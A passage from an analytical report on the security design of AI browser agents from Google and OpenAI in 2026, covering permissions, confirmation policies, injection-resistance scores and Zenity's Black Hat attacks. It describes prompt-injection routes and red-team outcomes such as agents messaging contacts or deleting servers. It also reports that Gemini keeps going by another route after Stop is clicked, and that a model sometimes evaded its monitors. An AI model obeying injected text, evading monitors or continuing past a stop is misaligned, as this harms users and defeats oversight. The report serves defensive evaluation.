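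Auto browse reached Android phones in the United States on August 18, 2026, as Dsilva (2026) announced in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*. Google had promised in *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* that phones would get the same security protections as desktops. On October 7, Kumari (2026) reported in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India* that paying subscribers in India could use auto browse on desktops and phones. Google's help page called the feature experimental in April and still did in August.

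### A stop button that may not end the task

Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can also use auto browse, either in the user's local Chrome or in a remote browser. Chrome asks the user for permission the first time it connects to Spark, and Spark then asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing.

Spark's access depends on which browser it uses. In local Chrome, it can access every site where the user is signed in and, with permission, use saved passwords. In the remote browser, it stops at a login page until the user takes over. If the user closes the laptop during a task, Spark may switch to the remote browser.

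Gemini may also switch after the user tells it to stop. According to the help page, clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing there, but Gemini then looks for another way to continue and may use the remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click a separate stop button in Spark. This is a poor design for an emergency, because someone who has just seen the agent open the wrong account will expect the nearest stop button to end the whole task.

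### The end of Project Mariner

Google shut down Project Mariner about three months after it released auto browse. In a notice on the tool's page, Google gave the date as May 4, 2026, wrote that "its technology voyaged to other Google products", and directed users to Gemini Agent for complex tasks. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) carries an article in which PCMag quotes the notice and reports that the closure came without warning.

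According to Digital Trends, Mariner's technology went into the Gemini API and Gemini Agent. Jacobs traces auto browse's architecture partly to Mariner as well. Mariner began as an extension in the user's Chrome, and Google later moved it to cloud machines. With auto browse, Google brought its agent back to the user's browser, this time with control over the browser's code as well as the extension's. Spark's remote browser continues a version of Mariner's cloud setup.

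### Which protections are guarantees

| Protection | What code enforces | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | The agent stays off sites outside the set | Which sites are relevant |
| Address check | The agent opens a self-written address only if it is known and public | Nothing |
| List of sensitive sites | A question before the agent opens a listed site | Nothing |
| Saved passwords | The planner doesn't receive the password | Nothing |
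| User Alignment Critic | A veto stops the action | Whether the action fits the task |
| Injection classifier | A detection stops the action | Whether the page is hostile |
| Purchases and messages | Some checks, which Google doesn't specify | Whether the step needs the user |

Only three of these protections don't depend on a model's judgment, and each covers a narrow case. Agent Origin Sets are more important but less certain, because a model has to set the boundary before Chrome can strictly enforce it.

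This arrangement is still better than leaving every step to a model's judgment. A shopping task might involve 50 actions on three sites, so the gating function has only three decisions to get right, compared with the Critic's 50. Neither reads the attacker's page, but they may still make the same mistakes, because the check on new sites is a variant of the Critic, and Google built the Critic with the same family of models as the planner.

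A broad request weakens all of these judgments. If someone asks the agent to go through their email and deal with whatever is due, the inbox, the bank and any company that has sent a bill are all relevant. An attacker's fake invoice would lead the agent to a site that seems as relevant as the real ones. The list of sensitive sites would help at the bank, and the user should have to finalize the payment, but those protections work only if the user spots the fake.

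### Missing test results

Google tests this design with an automated system that builds hostile websites in a sandbox, according to Parker. The system starts with attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce variations. It gives priority to attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and to attacks that could do lasting harm, such as theft of money or login details. Engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change to the product.

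Parker doesn't publish that rate, or a recall or false alarm rate for the Critic or the classifier, so readers can't compare auto browse with Claude in Chrome on the evidence Google has released. The architecture gives some reason to expect good results against theft across sites, but Anthropic's safeguards also looked effective until stronger attacks appeared.

Google's products for developers have a similar gap. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* relies on the safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Google built it from, but tests of a general model are a poor measure of how an agent behaves on a hostile website. The card also mentions other evaluations and red-teaming. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* criticized Google for claiming to have trained a newer model against prompt injection without publishing supporting research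 or red-team results.

The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* mentions an earlier case in which someone injected instructions into Gemini through a calendar entry. Auto browse can use information from connected Google apps, so hostile text can reach it through those apps as well as through websites. To guard against this, Google sorts the planner's other tools into those that read and those that write, and checks that each call suits the task. On its help page, Google advises users to be especially watchful when they use connected apps in the same chat.

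The University of Washington researchers who demonstrated theft between websites also found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini. Agent Origin Sets should prevent this kind of attack, so the finding is a reason to doubt that Google's limits were as complete in practice as in design. But it does not show that an attack could get past every layer of defense in auto browse.

Google has responded to such doubts by offering researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Parker describes security for web agents as "an emerging domain". A bounty is a good way to find individual vulnerabilities, but it can't show how often attacks succeed. Outsiders would know that only if Google published the success rate its engineers already measure.

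## July to December 2026: ChatGPT Work replaces ChatGPT agent and Atlas

In July 2026, OpenAI began to roll out ChatGPT Work and announced the end of Atlas. ChatGPT Work is a mode of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. It can use a cloud browser on OpenAI's machines, a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, or the user's own Chrome. OpenAI launched the cloud browser with very tight limits and lifted the most important of them within two months.

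### Public pages only

Like Operator's remote browser, the cloud browser has no access to the tabs, saved passwords or cookies on the user's computer. In July, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages. It did not accept credentials, use a password manager or complete payments. If a website required a login or a payment, the task stopped and the user had to continue it themselves.

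This was stricter than logged-out mode in Atlas, where users could still approve a login during a task. Even an attacker with full control of the model could not open the user's inbox through the cloud browser, because the browser had no way to log in.

Private data could still reach the agent through connected apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent tracked a package using details from the user's email and a public tracking page, so it handled private messages and a third party's web page in the same task. It could also fill in public forms, which gave a successful attacker a way to send the data out.

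The limits made the cloud browser much less useful than ChatGPT agent. It could find a flight or a shop with the right shoes in stock, but it could not book the flight or buy the shoes. The limits were still a sensible start for an agent that could work while the user was away.

Website owners also have some control, because the cloud browser signs its requests so that a site's bot filter can recognize it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work’s cloud browser allowlisting*, one such filter kept its existing entry for ChatGPT Agent, where site owners can review what they allow.

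### A login form the model can't see

On August 25, OpenAI let users sign in to websites in the cloud browser. The November version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the procedure:

1. The agent reaches a supported login page and pauses.
2. A separate review model checks the request, and where the user's information would go, for signs of phishing.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a sign-in form, along with the website's address and a preview. The user can also inspect the live website.
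4. The user enters a username and password, plus a security code if the site asks for one. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, so the agent's model doesn't see them, and OpenAI doesn't store them.
5. ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires.

Operator's takeover mode also kept passwords from the model, but a user could still type one into a convincing fake page. The risk is greater with an agent than in ordinary browsing because the agent chose the route to the page, and the user may not have seen that route. The review model is a good response, but OpenAI gives no recall or false alarm rate for it. If the review model misses a fake page, people may be more willing to enter a password because the request comes from ChatGPT.

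The form does not work everywhere. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, reports results from the day after the launch. He could not get the feature to work in Safari on his Mac, and some websites blocked the login. On his iPhone, he signed in to one simple site with the form but had to take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA on another.

Voorhees then found that he could use both accounts from his Mac, because the sessions belonged to the cloud browser, not his phone. One login therefore gives the agent access to the account in later tasks started on any of the user's devices.

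Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that the lasting session is a greater concern than the password. A session cookie opens the account without the password or the second factor, and it is stored on a computer the user can't see. ChatGPT agent's remote browser had the same weakness, and users still have to clear the data themselves, for one site or all sites.

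### Permission to visit and permission to act

OpenAI offers three settings for websites that the agent has not used before:

| Setting | What happens before the agent opens a new site |
|---|---|
| Always ask (the default) | The user reviews the request |
| Auto approve | ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe |
| Always allow | Nothing, and OpenAI advises against this setting |

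Users can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting.

Even on an allowed site, ChatGPT is supposed to ask for confirmation in the chat before it takes an action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. OpenAI gives bookings and payments as examples.

Permission to use a website has to be separate from permission to take consequential actions on it, because one website usually offers both harmless and consequential actions. Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to compare electricity plans. ChatGPT has to sign in to the utility's website and read the user's bills, and the same website has a button that switches the contract. If allowing the site also allowed ChatGPT to press that button, the user would have to let it switch them to a contract they hadn't seen just to get a comparison.

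Confirmations can't replace site permissions either. Reading a bill would not trigger a confirmation, because it commits the user to nothing, but an attacker may want the information in the bill. For private data that the agent only reads, the site permission is the user's main chance to refuse.

Automatic approval weakens this check. A dangerous task can involve safe addresses, as when an agent buying shoes reads a comment on a shopping site that sends it to the user's real inbox. Voorhees describes the setting as checking a site's relevance as well as its risk. A relevance check would help, because an inbox has little to do with buying shoes, but OpenAI's help page mentions only whether the address seems unsafe. Anthropic's automatic approval goes further by screening individual actions.

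### Work without the user

Watch mode in ChatGPT agent paused work on sensitive sites when the user left. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and OpenAI's help page makes no exception for email or banks. According to OpenAI, the browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

Watch mode therefore does not seem to have survived in the cloud browser. The closest equivalent in ChatGPT's other browsers is advice that users of the Chrome extension must remember to follow, whereas software enforced watch mode. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* told users to avoid sending highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the task required it and they were present to review each prompt.

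In July, the cloud browser could work in the background but had no signed-in accounts. In August, OpenAI let it work unattended in signed-in accounts, which watch mode was meant to prevent.

Site permissions provide some of the protection that watch mode did. If a hostile email contains instructions to send a security code to an unfamiliar website, the agent by default asks the user before opening that site. But site permissions don't prevent an attack that stays on a site the user has allowed. An agent with access to an inbox could forward the code by email, and only the model itself, a monitor or a confirmation request could stop it.

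Losing Watch mode may matter little in practice. It did not seem to start on either of the two sites where Willison tested it in Atlas, and many people want an agent so that they can do something else while it works. For most tasks, it is reasonable to ask an absent user about only a few important steps. But this makes missed confirmations more serious, because nobody is watching when the agent goes ahead without asking.

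### ChatGPT in the user's own Chrome

On October 15, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's Chrome extension so that ChatGPT could act in the user's open tabs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could already use signed-in websites through an extension, and ChatGPT's extension had been able to read open tabs since July, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Chrome extension can now read your tabs* (2026).

In ChatGPT's Chat mode, the extension can gather information from open tabs. In Work mode, it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files. Rijo notes in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) that OpenAI announced the update for all plans without making clear whether they all include tab control.

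The agent can use accounts where the user is already signed in, which brings back the main risk of Atlas. The permissions described in OpenAI's June guide limit that access, though the October version may differ in some details.

By default, the agent asks before using each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. There is also a list of blocked sites. A setting that OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk" turns off these questions.

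Browsing history needs its own approval. A site permission exposes one website, but the history can reveal search terms, internal company addresses and activity from the user's other devices. The agent has to ask each time before using the history, and OpenAI offers no "always allow" option. This is one of the better safeguards in the extension because users can't turn off the prompt and forget about it. It does not protect the entries after approval, and OpenAI warns that a malicious page could increase the risk of the agent copying them somewhere unintended.

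OpenAI's own software enforces most of these limits. Chrome gives the extension permission to read and change data on all websites, so Chrome would not stop it from opening a site on OpenAI's blocklist. The exception is uploading files from the computer, which the user has to allow first through a separate Chrome setting.

OpenAI also loosened its rule on memory. It launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off, but according to the June guide, the Chrome agent can use saved memories if Codex's memory feature is on.

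### The browser in the desktop app

The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies and history. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages and for work the user wants to keep inside the app, and recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need existing logins.

| | Cloud browser | Built-in browser | Chrome extension |
|---|---|---|---|
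| Where it runs | OpenAI's machines | ChatGPT desktop app | The user's Chrome |
| Accounts within reach | Those the user signs in to there | Those the user signs in to there | All those signed in to in the Chrome profile |
| New websites | Asks by default | Asks by default | Asks by default |
| Runs with the user's computer off | Yes | No | No |

The choice of browser now provides much of the protection that logged-out mode provided in Atlas. If a user never signs in to anything in the built-in browser, an attacker has no accounts to use there. This separation is less firm than a logged-out setting, though, because ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the user already has a login there. Accepting the suggestion saves the user from typing a password but moves the task to the browser with the most accounts.

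The built-in browser lets the user and ChatGPT see the same page, which makes supervision easier than in the cloud. ChatGPT can also download files in this browser, unlike the agent in Atlas, and it "may ask" before saving one.

The built-in browser can also use site tools, which are functions that a website offers directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that a tool works only on the page that provides it and that ChatGPT does not support tools provided only by embedded content. An advertisement embedded in a shop's page therefore can't add a tool.

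Companies get more control than individual users. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that the new model's computer use was off by default for enterprises at launch. OpenAI also described controls over approved websites and desktop apps, file transfers, browsing history, and which actions need a person's confirmation.

### Confirmation rules that a developer can change

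OpenAI changed how it trains models to ask for confirmation before it released ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the change. Earlier models learned a single confirmation policy during training. GPT-5.4 learned to follow confirmation policies that it receives as text:

1. OpenAI sets a platform policy for high-risk actions.
2. A developer who builds on the model can add a policy in the developer message, the part of the prompt that holds the developer's instructions.
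3. When the model is about to take an action, it is supposed to work out what these policies require and ask the user if necessary.

OpenAI links this design to its instruction hierarchy, which it trains models to use to rank instructions by their source. A developer's policy should therefore not override OpenAI's rules, and text on a web page should not override either.

OpenAI can now fix a gap in its policy by editing text instead of retraining the model. Developers can also adjust the rules to suit the task. A company could let its agent file small expense claims without asking but require approval before it changes an employee's bank details. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents such policies as a way to suit "different levels of risk tolerance".

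The same flexibility lets a developer remove useful questions. In the card, OpenAI does not list the high-risk actions its platform policy covers, so it is unclear how far a developer can loosen the rules. Training a model to follow a written policy does not guarantee that it will, so a developer who needs certainty has to enforce approval in software.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the new method could let end users customize their own policies, for example by making them stricter, but it did not launch this feature. ChatGPT users can still put a rule in their request. In one of OpenAI's October examples for the Chrome extension, the user asks ChatGPT to fill in a registration form and stop before submitting it.

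OpenAI built a new confirmation test for GPT-5.4, on which higher scores are better, and also ran older models on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) add results for later models.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
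| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

General confirmations did not improve over these releases. GPT-5.6 Sol's small drop on financial transactions may be chance, since OpenAI does not give the number of test cases. A real drop would matter because ChatGPT Work used GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026), when the cloud browser gained access to accounts.

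At 93%, the model fails to ask about one action in 14. If someone delegated one such action each working day, the model would go ahead without asking once or twice a month. Most of these actions would be what the user wanted, but the user would find out about the others only afterward.

### Whether ChatGPT still refuses bank transfers

OpenAI trained Operator and ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers and stock trades even if the user would approve them. The help page for the cloud browser lists payments among the actions that need confirmation. It contains no ban on transfers or trades, only a general note that ChatGPT "may restrict an action". The computer-use sections of the system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 report scores for whether the model asks for confirmation before financial transactions, but not for whether it refuses them.

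This suggests that OpenAI now lets users approve at least some transactions. It is unclear whether ChatGPT will carry out a transfer or a trade, because the help page neither permits nor forbids them by name, and the platform policy may still prohibit them.

The difference would be important. Suppose that an agent is about to send money to the wrong account and that users notice 80% of such errors when it asks them. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks and asked before every transaction in its test. The share of wrong transfers that would go through is then

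0.11 × (1 − 0.80) ≈ 2%.

If GPT-5.6 Sol relies on confirmation alone and asks 98% of the time, the share is

1 − 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 22%,

or about ten times as high. The calculation treats the layers as independent and combines results from different tests, so it is only a rough guide. A newer model may also make fewer wrong transfers in the first place. Still, better confirmations could not close the gap, because even an agent that always asked would let through the 20% of errors that users miss.

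### Better resistance to injection

The GPT-5.4 card reports resistance of 99.8% to injections that arrive through connectors and 97.8% to those in function calls, which are requests to outside tools. OpenAI took both tests from data it used for training and cautions that they do not measure how well the model handles new attacks. The results are also only indirect evidence of how well a model resists injections while clicking through a website.

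Progress was uneven. On the connector test, GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of attacks in April, so about 18 times as many succeeded as against GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops these tests because recent models had saturated them. It reports that resistance to injections hidden in third-party content, tested with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, which may make the test easier for the model.

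The new rate is an average over queries. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would have a

1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 19%

chance of at least one success, compared with 98% at the old rate. Successes probably cluster, so both figures are likely to be too high, but the improvement is large.

Astra also makes fewer mistakes when no one is attacking it. The agency Tenten reports that, in OpenAI's internal test of computer use, the rate of unintended behavior fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with Astra. Auto-Review, presumably an automated check on the model's actions, lowered Sol's rate by about 80%, to 4.3%, but Astra's by only a quarter, to 1.8%. The mistakes a better model still makes may be ones that a reviewer also finds hard to recognize.

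OpenAI has added a monitor for misaligned behavior to all of Astra's tool use outside the company. It found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This is weak evidence about ordinary browsing tasks, but a reason not to treat the monitor as a full replacement for human supervision.

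### The August 2026 tests of AI browsers

On August 5, researchers from the security company Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) lists the products as Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, and Chrome with Gemini. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports more than 20 security issues in total.

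| Product | What the researchers got the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Atlas | Message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts and make private code public |
| Comet | Steal saved passwords and take over a computer |
| Claude extension | Send phishing emails and log in to accounts with emailed security codes |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a malicious website that ran malware |
| Chrome with Gemini | Delete a user's cloud servers |

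Press accounts differ on which product did best. In SC Media's view, only Chrome did well, partly because the researchers could not make it interfere with local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address. Gulf News reported that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. Neither account gives attack success rates, so the tests show that each product could fail but not how the products rank.

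Google was the only company to fix every flaw that Zenity reported to it. The others had already seen some of the flaws, could not reproduce them or did not think them worth fixing. Perplexity, however, fixed the one that gave Comet access to local files. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to other browsing features.

In one of the Atlas tests, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing a purchase on Amazon, but the order went through when Amazon's own shopping assistant placed it. The guardrail worked but didn't protect the user, because OpenAI can make its own agent ask before buying something but has no control over a shop's agent.

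Artem Chaikin, who had found the weakness in Comet a year earlier, presented a separate study at the same conference. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, his attacks on Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser could lead to data theft and account takeovers despite safeguards that included user approval.

OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes the Zenity findings as causing significant harm to users. This overstates the harm, because the press accounts describe demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on the public.

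Zenity did not test the cloud browser, which could not yet sign in to websites, or the October extension, which did not yet exist. The Atlas results are most relevant to the extension, since both can use the user's signed-in accounts. In the WhatsApp test, the user had asked Atlas only to sign up for a newsletter. With the extension's default settings, ChatGPT should ask before it opens WhatsApp for the first time, and that user would have good reason to decline. A user who had already chosen to always allow WhatsApp would not be asked.
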